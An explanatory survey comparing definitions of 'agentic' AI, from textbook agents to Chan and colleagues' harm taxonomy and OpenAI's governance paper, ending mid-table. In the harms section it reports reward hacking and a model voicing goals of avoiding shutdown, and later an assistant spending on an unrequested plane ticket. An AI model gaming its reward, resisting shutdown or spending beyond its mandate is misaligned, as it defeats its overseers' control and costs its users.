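# Definitions of "agentic" AI in policy and industry documents, 2023 to 2025

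## What "agent" meant before 2023 and why the word needed defining

"Agentic" AI is a loose label for artificial intelligence systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Such a system might search the web, run code, send messages or spend money to pursue a goal set by a person, who may watch every step, some steps or none. Between 2023 and 2025 the label spread from research papers into product marketing and regulators' guidance, and people used it to mean different things. Some called any program that sends a prompt to a language model (software that produces text in response to text) an agent, while others reserved the word for systems that choose their own next step. The difference matters much more when a test, contract or law applies only to agents than it does in conversation.

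The noun "agent" was used in AI long before the label "agentic". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its first indexed use in the field to a 1973 paper that described a unit of computation as "an active agent which plays a role on cue". Use of the word grew rapidly in the 1990s, when most of the definitions that later writers borrow or argue against were written.

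### The textbook agent and the thermostat

The standard account comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be regarded as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A function that maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action fully describes its behaviour. Russell and Norvig's first example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square.

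A thermostat meets this definition because it has a sensor that reads the temperature, an actuator that switches the heating, and a rule that links the two. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig concede that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when it receives "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, "not an absolute characterization that divides the world into agents and non-agents", and its breadth did no harm because no one's obligations depended on the word.

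Researchers who wanted the word to exclude something had to add conditions. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. Their own definition requires a system to sense and act over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, which runs once and stops, and whose output would not normally change its next input. It still includes a thermostat, because the heat it switches on affects the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accepted that result and thought the class too large to be useful without further restrictions. They also reviewed about ten rival definitions and suspected that each was based on the examples its author had in mind, which may also be true of the definitions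 of 2023 to 2025.

In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) distinguished a weak notion of agency (autonomy, social ability, reactivity and goal-directed initiative) from a stronger one that adds mental concepts such as belief and intention. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. A 2026 national edition keeps this wording. A thermostat arguably meets the ISO/IEC definition if a set temperature counts as a goal. oneM2M, a standards partnership for connected devices, nevertheless applies the same definition to agents that run on today's large models.

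Autonomy, the property that recurs most often in these accounts, had no settled meaning either. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions, which makes autonomy largely a matter of learning. Wooldridge and Jennings meant operating without direct human intervention and with some control over one's own actions. ISO/IEC calls a system "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside oversight, and "automated" if it merely runs without human intervention under specified conditions. A plain thermostat is therefore automated under the ISO/IEC standard, more or less autonomous for Wooldridge and Jennings, and not autonomous at all for Russell and Norvig. Policy writing since 2023 mostly stays close to Wooldridge and Jennings, treating autonomy as the extent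 to which a system acts without a human approving or directing each step.

### How a language model comes to act

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers connect that text to other programs. *ReAct* (2022) introduced an early way of doing this, a prompting style in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions on tasks such as question answering and web navigation. The reasoning does not affect the outside world, but an action returns an observation that the model can use in its next piece of reasoning.

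Current products rely on tool calls, which are requests by the model to run an outside function. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the format its inputs must take. The model can then reply normally or output a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Code outside the model reads the request, carries it out, for example by querying a database or writing a file, and adds the result to the conversation.

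The code then queries the model again with the result included, and repeats this cycle, called the agent loop, until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop as the core of every AI agent and explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. In one example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, its introductory file. The model's first tool call specifies a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt. A second tool call must then write the diagram into the file, a step that Bolin omits but the ending requires. Codex runs this call too, and the model then makes no further calls and reports that it has added the diagram.

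Much of what people mean by agency depends on the code around the model. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent, the developer decides which tools run without asking, which need approval and which the system blocks. The developer can also cap the number of cycles or the money spent, but there is no cap by default. In the guide's example, a model asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. A cap of two cycles would have stopped it before the edit. Two installations of the same model can therefore differ widely in autonomy and in tool access (the outside functions a system can call and the permissions attached to them), and a definition based only on the model would miss these differences.

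The loop can also be hidden from the user. For web search, Anthropic runs it on its own servers, and after a single request the system may search several times, reading the results and choosing what to do next, before the user sees an answer. Whether that makes the chatbot an agent depends on the definition.

### Why the old word was no longer enough

Once language models could call tools, writers began to use "agent" for nearly every system built from these models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found the word applied to products ranging from single-step systems, with one prompt and one response, to multi-step customer-support systems. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, the agents are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions; in the other, they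 learn by trial and error to play hide and seek.

Companies and journalists were no more consistent. Bent quotes LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, as calling a system an agent if it uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, the order in which its steps run. The technology news site VentureBeat described agents as software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI. A program that always summarises an invoice and then files it could fit VentureBeat's description, if summarising counts as reasoning, but it wouldn't fit LangChain's because a programmer fixed the order of steps in advance.

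*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data-protection authority CNIL, reports that web searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" climbed slowly from late 2022, then rose sharply from November 2024. In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, counted around ten proposed definitions. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned thirty years earlier that "agent" might become a "noise" term if its meaning was not discussed.

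### Graded and threshold definitions

The definitions come in two forms. Under a graded definition, systems are more or less agentic, with no cut-off. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, define levels that rise as control over the program passes from people to the system. A threshold definition, such as Franklin and Graesser's, sorts systems into agents and non-agents by stated conditions. Bent combines the two by setting minimum requirements and then placing the systems that meet them on five separate scales.

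A threshold definition is attractive because it classifies every system as either agentic or not. But it can treat two systems as different in kind when they differ by only one permission. A graded definition avoids this problem, but it doesn't settle how to rank systems that score differently on different scales. Suppose one system can reach a company's whole network but needs an employee to approve every tool call, while another can reach only a calendar but works unchecked. The first has more tool access and the second has more autonomy, so neither is more agentic overall until somebody decides how much weight to give each scale.

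Anyone can turn a graded definition into a threshold by picking a point on the scale, but the scale itself provides no basis for choosing that point. Regulators still hadn't solved this problem in August 2026, when Darous asked at what level of autonomy a language model should count as an agent.

### What a definition is for

How much precision a definition needs depends on its job. It may describe a trend, select systems for study, or trigger a legal duty.

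A definition used to describe a trend only has to make clear what "more agentic" would look like. It can leave borderline cases undecided, because describing the trend doesn't require classifying them.

Selecting systems for study requires a more precise definition, because two researchers with the same list of products should end up with the same sample. Bent criticizes several agent benchmarks for testing supposed components of agency without defining "agent", which leaves competing benchmarks with different unstated assumptions. Still, a researcher can choose a boundary and publish it, and later studies can revise it if it was a poor choice.

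A legal duty needs a much more precise definition. People must be able to tell in advance, from facts they can check, whether the duty applies to them, and an authority must be able to prove that it applies to a company that would rather avoid it.

The claim that AI systems are becoming more agentic because they reach goals with less and less supervision is clear as a description of a trend, and may well be true. The same wording may be harder to apply in a law, such as one that requires a log of every action by any system that "reaches goals with limited supervision". For example, a shop buys a program that handles refund requests, and in January an employee approves each refund. Without any change to the model or the code, the shop lets the program pay refunds under €50 without approval in March, and drops approval altogether in June.

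The trend description only has to say that the system became more agentic in March and again in June. The law has to specify the day the logging duty began and whether the seller or the shop owed it, and neither can be determined from the words "limited supervision". Lawmakers could name the responsible party and write a firmer condition, such as that the program can make a payment without a person's approval. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would miss a program that reads thousands of private messages unsupervised and never pays anyone, even though many people would call that program agentic.

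### The documents compared

The main documents, by date, with their writers and intended readers:

- 2023: Chan and colleagues, a group of academic researchers, wrote a paper on the harms to expect from increasingly agentic systems, built around four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, for people who study or regulate algorithmic systems.
- 2023: Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a governance paper for those who develop, deploy and use agentic AI, and for policymakers.
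- 2024: Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University wrote a critique of agent evaluation for researchers who build and test agents.
- 2024: Anthropic wrote a practical guide for software developers who build on language models.
- 2024: The European Union adopted its AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies and contains no definition of an agent.
- 2025: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote a framework for people who work on the governance of agents.
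- 2025: Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote a position paper for developers and researchers.
- 2025: Bent, at Duke University, wrote a proposal for AI researchers, with policymakers as a second audience.
- By August 2026: The European Commission, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the Spanish data-protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor had each published wording of their own, chiefly for organisations that must follow the rules they oversee.

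## Agency as a set of risk factors: the harms taxonomy of Chan and colleagues (2023)

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, the earliest of these documents, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wanted researchers who study algorithmic harm to anticipate it, not just react to it. The paper appeared at a conference on the fairness and accountability of algorithms in June 2023, a few months after the release of AutoGPT, a program that chained calls to a language model to carry out tasks on a user's computer.

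Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to stress that designers do not necessarily control what a system does if it learns from data. Such a system can produce outcomes nobody foresaw even when it contains no bug, so they thought it misleading to assume that designers have this control, as some writers on accountability had. Their account covers only algorithmic systems and sets aside consciousness and moral agency.

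### Four characteristics and no cut-off

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. Each is a matter of degree:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide when nobody has concretely specified how.
- Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
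- Goal-directedness is how far the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve "a particular quantifiable objective".
- Long-term planning is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

Underspecification depends on the system as well as its instructions. A vague request doesn't make a pocket calculator more agentic, because the calculator can do nothing with it. Long-term planning is a broad factor. A climate model that forecasts temperatures for 2080 scores highly on it because it predicts so far ahead, even though it only produces numbers for people to read.

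Chan and colleagues chose a graded definition because fields define agency so differently that confusion and disagreement are common. Under their definition, a system has more agency the more of the four characteristics it has, "particularly in combination".

Chan and colleagues don't explain why the combination matters, but simple cases suggest a reason. A thermostat acts directly on the world, but only by a rule that somebody wrote. A chatbot that drafts a holiday itinerary works out how to meet a loose request, but the traveller still decides whether to book. If the chatbot also books the flights, it carries out choices that nobody specified or checked. But Chan and colleagues give no rule for combining the four factors, so the usual ranking problem of graded definitions remains. They also leave out the difficulty of the goal, which OpenAI's governance paper made central six months later.

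Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, records what is relevant and edits the text. With a more agentic system, the user would only name the topic, and the system would search the internet for related work by itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI research model that browsed the web, could already do this to some extent.

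Chan and colleagues don't score the example, but underspecification clearly rises, since the user no longer says which papers matter. Long-term planning also rises if the results of one search shape the next. Directness rises less because, although no human steps in between searches, somebody still reads the resulting document before anything else happens. Goal-directedness may hardly change, because a search engine also acts as if it were maximising the relevance of its results. Chan and colleagues add that the user would not need to choose the papers "or be able to", so the convenience comes with a loss of control.

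### What principal-agent theory supports

The list draws on principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to make decisions. If each party pursues its own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can offer incentives and monitor the agent, but both cost money and the principal usually still bears some loss. Eisenhardt (1989) wrote in *Agency Theory* that the problem arises when the two parties' goals conflict and the principal cannot easily verify what the agent is doing.

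Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent. The agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), sometimes toward distant goals (long-term planning), and the principal does not tell it how to do the work (underspecification). Eisenhardt's nearest equivalent to underspecification is low "programmability", her term for the degree to which someone can specify the right behaviour in advance. A shop cashier's job is far more programmable than a technology entrepreneur's, and an employer can more easily observe and judge the cashier's work. Similarly, the less people specify how a software system should do a task, the harder it should be to tell from watching the system whether its method is acceptable.

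This mapping leaves out goal-directedness, which is where the analogy is weakest. Human agents cause trouble partly because they have interests of their own. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Chan and colleagues cite as a precedent, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system's designer sets its goal, so in principle the two share it. A conflict arises when the stated goal differs from what people want. They compare this to a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, which looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. In contracts between people, law and custom can fill such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could also draw on law and custom, because they thought designers would almost never state a goal completely.

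AI agents also differ from employees in how they fail. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that they often fail through lack of competence, as when a customer-service system gives wrong information in an unfamiliar situation. Bonuses and penalties address an employee's motivation, so they don't help with incompetence. Monitoring might help, but Kolt expects it to be costly when systems work at superhuman speed and scale. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) rejects the hope that better technology will let people observe everything such systems do, because monitoring is expensive and a system's internal workings may not reveal what it is about to do.

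Principal-agent theory therefore gives good reason to worry about a system that decides how to do something and then does it unobserved, but much less reason to track exactly these four characteristics.

### The factory robot

Chan and colleagues leave autonomy off the list because they think the word combines things they want to keep separate. It corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three. They borrow a definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator, and note that many factory robots meet it. But they write that these robots "do not have agency", because the robots work strictly within the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product they are making.

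The four characteristics don't support this verdict. For example, a robot arm that welds car doors along a path programmed by an engineer has high directness of impact, since it joins metal with nobody approving each weld. Its goal-directedness is debatable, because an onlooker could describe it as pursuing a number of sound welds per hour or as replaying a set of movements. Its underspecification is close to nil because the engineer has specified the path. Its long-term planning is also close to nil, because the steps come in a fixed order and the robot makes no decisions along the way. The robot therefore has little agency, but on a graded definition its high directness means that it has some.

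The reasons they give are a bigger problem. The four characteristics do not include where a robot works or whether it has side effects, and these tests would also exclude systems that Chan and colleagues treat as increasingly agentic. One is the software that DeepMind and Google trained to control cooling in data centres, which also works within a building and, if all goes well, affects only what its designers intended. Another is AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, whose actions affected nothing beyond the board.

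They could have argued, more convincingly, that an engineer has specified what the welding robot does. On that basis, a robot that has learned to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin has more agency than the welding robot, even if both stand behind the same safety fence. The distinction between autonomy and agency is still useful for drafting rules, because a rule triggered by autonomy alone would cover every welding robot that runs through the night.

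### How the subject differs from automated decision-making

Chan and colleagues regard their work as a continuation of the extensive research on automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention in areas such as health care, criminal justice and public services. They accept that many of the same harms apply. In their view, "agency" differs from automated decision-making in emphasising that someone sets a task without giving low-level instructions for solving it. They are also concerned with systems that can make decisions in an open-ended environment over long time horizons.

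The contrast in instructions is weaker than it looks. Suppose a city uses a program to reject applications for housing benefit, and no official reviews the rejections. If the program learned from past cases, nobody specified how it should weigh an applicant's income against family size, so it is underspecified to some degree as well as direct in its impact. But it does not plan, since it decides applications one at a time and no decision is a step toward a later one.

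Chan and colleagues thought earlier research had neglected more agentic systems because few were in wide public use. Their number soon grew. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 agentic systems as of the end of 2024, about half of them deployed in the second half of that year.

### From characteristics to harms

The paper groups harms by type and does not match each one to a characteristic, so readers have to partly reconstruct the links. These links also vary considerably in strength.

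Chan and colleagues argue most fully for the link between long-term planning and systemic or delayed harms, which pervade society or appear long after their cause. Their main example is a recommendation system that learns by trial and error to maximise a long-run measure such as engagement. Companies including YouTube and Meta had already deployed such systems. A system like this can raise engagement either by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like, and several studies that Chan and colleagues cite find an incentive to change people's preferences. These studies don't establish that the harm occurs, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect in live products remains an open problem.

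Their other examples of delayed harm support the argument less well. They mention a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the US, but they don't show that it planned ahead. Many small decisions could have added up to the same result. They also concede that many harms people attribute to social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long horizons.

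The clearest evidence on goal-directedness concerns reward hacking, in which a system exploits its measure of success in a way its designers didn't intend. A system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the track and turned in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. Chan and colleagues also cite research in which larger models or longer training led to abrupt increases in reward hacking. Experiments support the link between goal-directedness and reward hacking well, but the claim that reward hacking could have extremely negative outcomes in finance, health care or law is a forecast.

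Chan and colleagues are more cautious about whether agentic systems might seek money or influence as a means to other ends. In one experiment they cite, a language model given more reinforcement learning (training by reward) more often produced text expressing goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown. They warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it, and say only that such training "plausibly" increases agency.

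Underspecification and directness contribute most to the loss of collective decision-making power. A system that needs fewer instructions and less supervision is cheaper to run and may find solutions that people would miss, as AlphaGo did. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to hand over more functions, and the risk to society may be too small to deter any one of them. Planning increases the risk, because people who understand each decision may still not understand the strategy behind them. Chan and colleagues hold that communities govern themselves only if they know why decisions are made. They argue for each step, and the incentives are real enough, but they cite no community that has lost power in this way, and they stress that the outcome is avoidable.

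Chan and colleagues mostly assert the link between agency and concentration of power. Large companies produce most large-scale results in machine learning, and greater scale tends to produce more agentic systems, so they find it "plausible" that these companies will profit most. They add that such systems could take over tasks that algorithms could not then do, such as running a business, which would extend the influence of the people who control them. The argument rests on the systems' usefulness and the cost of building them, and depends little on the four characteristics. It would apply to any expensive software that many people came to depend on.

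### Does the word "agent" hide who is responsible?

Some critics object to calling software an agent because the label draws attention away from the people who build and use it. Chan and colleagues discuss earlier writers who called AI agency a myth that masks human agency. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes "agentic AI" as a consequential myth that shifts perceived responsibility from institutions to machines, and proposes the term "delegated human agency" instead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about everyday phrases such as "the AI decided".

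Chan and colleagues share the concern but reach the opposite conclusion. They treat agency and responsibility as separate, so a system can be agentic while humans remain fully responsible for it. They argue that the law already works this way for people, since an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also want attention to extend beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company culture that shape their choices. They counter that people who rule out agency in software by definition will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to it.

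They are right that saying a system worked out its own method does not logically imply anything about who should pay for the damage. But the critics worry about what people will infer from the word, and a careful definition in a research paper does little to change that.

Air Canada has tried this excuse. In 2022 its chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on such defences, recounts the case and reports no example of a defendant succeeding with one. Air Canada made the argument even though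 its chatbot had only answered questions and so would score low on directness and planning.

California has since enacted the bill. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused" the harm (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). This rule applies to AI in general, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the system was an agent. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

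Chan and colleagues use "agency" to stress that these systems can behave in ways their developers didn't foresee. This is awkward because a developer accused of negligence would want to show something close to that. The comparison with employment has a similar weakness. Negligent hiring holds employers liable for their own carelessness, so it offers little to a victim if the company chose and tested its system with care. Kolt also reports that a leading statement of US agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. He quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's warning that the analogy with agents "presumes an underlying responsibility" on the part of the AI system. Chesterman adds that human principals are not liable when an agent exceeds its actual or apparent authority.

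The reply therefore defends the definition well but is a poor guide to liability. A legislature can keep people responsible directly, as California did, regardless of what the software is called.

### The first AI Agent Index

Chan and colleagues define agency as a matter of degree, but they suggest that society might agree on "a threshold of agency as a deployment bar" and keep systems above it out of sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. They don't say where the threshold should lie, and they call for further work on measuring agency.

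Casper and colleagues had to decide which systems to include in their index, published in February 2025. The index adopts no formal definition of an AI agent but follows Chan and colleagues "loosely", treating systems as agentic if they show a combination of the four characteristics to a significant degree. It defines long-term planning as reasoning about how to approach a problem, making a plan and carrying it out step by step, so prediction alone no longer counts and the climate model would score nothing.

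The index also attributes the new risks that agentic systems add to those of language models to the four characteristics, citing Chan and colleagues alongside later work. For example, a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, such as by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agentic system can hack a website itself. This example illustrates directness of impact well but does little to illustrate the other three characteristics. The index's data can't be used to test the claim, because the 33 fields for each system don't cover real-world safety incidents.

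Casper and colleagues left out of the index any system without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, judged on the four characteristics, which excluded several customer-service products. They also left out systems that could not handle a diverse range of tasks, such as programs that only propose fixes to code, though breadth is not one of the four characteristics. Kolt, who co-wrote the index, also cites Chan and colleagues for his own definition, but his requires a system to carry out "complex" tasks "autonomously", a word Chan and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

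A comparison with a named product is easy to understand, but the product keeps changing. Chan and colleagues had used a literature-review system to illustrate greater agency. Less than two years later, ChatGPT-4o could similarly search the web and combine what it found, and by the end of 2024 that ability was part of the baseline a system had to exceed. The next edition of the index set countable thresholds instead.

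## Agenticness as the ability to reach complex goals: OpenAI's governance paper (2023)

In December 2023, six months after Chan and colleagues presented their four characteristics, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They wanted developers, companies and users to agree on basic safety practices, so that when a system causes harm, people can tell who failed to do their part. Like Chan and colleagues, they treat agency as a matter of degree, but they define their version, "agenticness", by what a system can accomplish.

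### The definition and its four components

Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as how far a system is able to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four components and illustrate each by comparing two systems:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human to reach, and how wide a range of goals the system could reach. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the same questions by subject.
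- Environmental complexity is how complex the surroundings are in which the system can reach a goal. A system that plays any board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based automated service, because they can handle requests that nobody foresaw.
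- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than one that needs a driver at all times.

The four components don't include long horizons or tool access, which many people associate with agents. Both appear only as examples of what can make an environment complex. Shavit and colleagues begin their discussion by saying that agentic systems work toward goals "over an extended period of time", but their definition leaves time out. Bent, who built on the four components, later added a separate dimension for time, called temporal coherence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes this as a system's ability to stay consistent across memory, context and intent.

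Tools are an odd fit for environmental complexity, because giving an assistant permission to make payments changes what it can do on a company's network without making the network more complex. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues also link tools to other components, since running code can help with independent execution and web browsing with adaptability. An assessor could therefore count one tool under several components and still have no record of what the system has permission to do.

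### What agenticness leaves out

Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness and from deserving moral consideration. They also separate it from self-motivation, because they generally expect humans to set the goals. An agentic system doesn't need a body. They consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots, although physical consequences, as with a driverless car, can raise the risks. A system also doesn't need to look or behave like a human to be agentic, though people may be more likely to see it as agentic if it does.

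These exclusions are consistent with the definition, since none of its four components refers to feelings, bodies or manners. The last exclusion is harder to defend. Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness is conceptually distinct from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities. They add that improvements in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. But goal complexity includes the range of goals a system could reach, which is very close to generality, and independent execution requires a system to reach its goals reliably, which is a matter of performance.

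### Can a system be highly agentic and bad at its task?

A system can be good at its task without being very agentic. For example, a spam filter may be almost perfect and still pursue only one simple goal. An agentic assistant might run a company's travel bookings well but write speeches badly. However, a system that fails at nearly everything it attempts can't be highly agentic under this definition, because it doesn't achieve complex goals.

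The paper's abstract refers to systems that pursue complex goals. If pursuit were enough, a program that worked on a hard problem for a week and got nowhere would qualify as agentic. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) took the stricter view that a system must also be able to reach its goals. He described an agent with the goal of optimising its own code. It started a new agent with the same instructions, which started another, and none of them did the work. Shavit treated this as a sign that the systems of the time were "not particularly good at being agentic". The agents needed no supervision to keep going, but they lacked competence.

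Shavit and colleagues cite *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper on measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence, for the idea that capability "unlocks" agency. The paper describes six levels of autonomy, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose among them and may prefer a lower one for safety. This is a good argument for separating capability from autonomy, because a shop can give its refund program more autonomy by no longer checking its decisions, without making the program any better. The argument doesn't apply to agenticness, which includes success in its definition.

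Later writers distinguished capability from autonomy more carefully. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On their account, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can work alone on simple tasks. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two five-level scales at the oil company ExxonMobil, one for what an agent can do and one for what the company allows it to do, with capability setting only an upper limit on permission. The company rated one of its data-engineering agents as highly capable but deliberately gave it less autonomy than its capability would have allowed.

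It is unclear whether such a restriction makes an agent less agentic under OpenAI's definition. It does if "can" refers to the system as the company has set it up, but not if "can" refers to the agent's potential. Bent reports that one advocacy group adopted OpenAI's definition under the name "agenticity" but added a second measure, "agentiality", for how much authority a system has to represent its user. Writers on public policy have already cited both measures.

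Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, show how researchers can separate an agentic property from capability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

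Each result is an average. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are inaccurate. Suppose choosing blocks at random produces a tower of 15 cm on average. Model A measures well enough to reach 17 cm, but it stops measuring early and reaches only 16 cm, so it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.5. Model B is worse at measuring and reaches 16 cm, the most it could, so it scores (16 − 15) ÷ (16 − 15) = 1. Model B scores higher for a tower of the same height because it used its full ability.

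Everitt and colleagues estimated the best possible result by testing each skill separately and simulating how well the model would do if it applied those skills fully. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

Researchers could similarly measure independent execution by comparing a system's results with and without a supervisor. A mediocre system would score highly if it did as well alone as with a supervisor. Shavit and colleagues instead ask whether the system reliably reaches its goals, so a low score could mean that it needs supervision or that it would fail even with supervision.

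### Competence or exposure to harm

Chan and colleagues give competence a much smaller role than OpenAI does. Their underspecification factor requires some success, but directness of impact covers unsupervised actions whether or not they succeed. For example, a purchasing program might use a company's credit card unchecked and order the wrong goods one time in three. Its directness of impact is high, but its independent execution, one of OpenAI's factors, is low because it is unreliable. If an update cuts the errors to one in a thousand, the program becomes more agentic by OpenAI's definition, while its directness of impact stays the same.

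Directness is the better indicator of accident risk, at least in this example, because the program did more damage before the update. This casts some doubt on Shavit's claim in the talk that the problems grow in proportion to how agentic a system is. The claim could still hold if people give reliable systems bigger jobs and stop checking their work. Shavit and colleagues expect something like this, and warn that companies under competitive pressure may adopt systems that succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases.

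Competence matters more when someone uses a system to do harm. An agent that can hold a convincing conversation and adapt to the victim's replies is far more useful to a fraudster than one that sends messages to the wrong people.

### Three parties and a plane ticket

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three main parties that influence what an agent does. The model developer creates the model and broadly determines its capabilities. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model, which includes writing its standing instructions, connecting its tools and providing an interface. The user starts a particular session and sets its goal. The EU AI Act uses "deployer" differently, for a party that uses a system under its own authority, so a business that is a user in OpenAI's scheme may be a deployer under the Act.

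These roles can overlap, as in the paper's example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the model developer because it made GPT-4, which the assistant runs on. It is also a system deployer because it hosts the model and connects it to tools, such as one for running code. The company that builds the app is a system deployer too, because it designs the interface, writes the standing instructions and supplies a template for email invitations. The customer who asks for a meeting is the user. If the app company trained GPT-4 further on its own data, it might also count as a model developer.

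In another of the paper's examples, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have acted to prevent this, so each can blame the others. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the system deployer could have blocked actions without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let a system with known faults spend money, and even the airline could have required a human to confirm the purchase.

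Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. If everyone knows which practices each party should follow, people can see afterward who didn't follow them. The paper doesn't fix each party's share of responsibility, which may depend on the setting. For example, more responsibility may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses an agent for diagnosis, but on the company when it sells a similar agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

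In "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", an assistant asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The example fits OpenAI's definition of agenticness rather poorly. The assistant can make this expensive mistake because it can pay without asking, but its failure to reach the goal counts against its agenticness. Under the definition, an assistant that bought the ingredients would be more agentic.

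### The seven practices

The paper's main contribution is a set of seven practices. Shavit and colleagues don't assign each practice to a component, but their reasons usually point to one or two:

| Practice | What it involves | Who would mainly do it | Closest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate suitability for the task | Testing whether the system works reliably in the conditions it will face | System deployer or user | Goal and environmental complexity |
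| Limit actions and require approval | Blocking some actions and asking the user before risky ones | System deployer | Independent execution |
| Set default behaviours | Making the system ask about unclear goals and prefer less disruptive actions | Model developer or system deployer | Adaptability |
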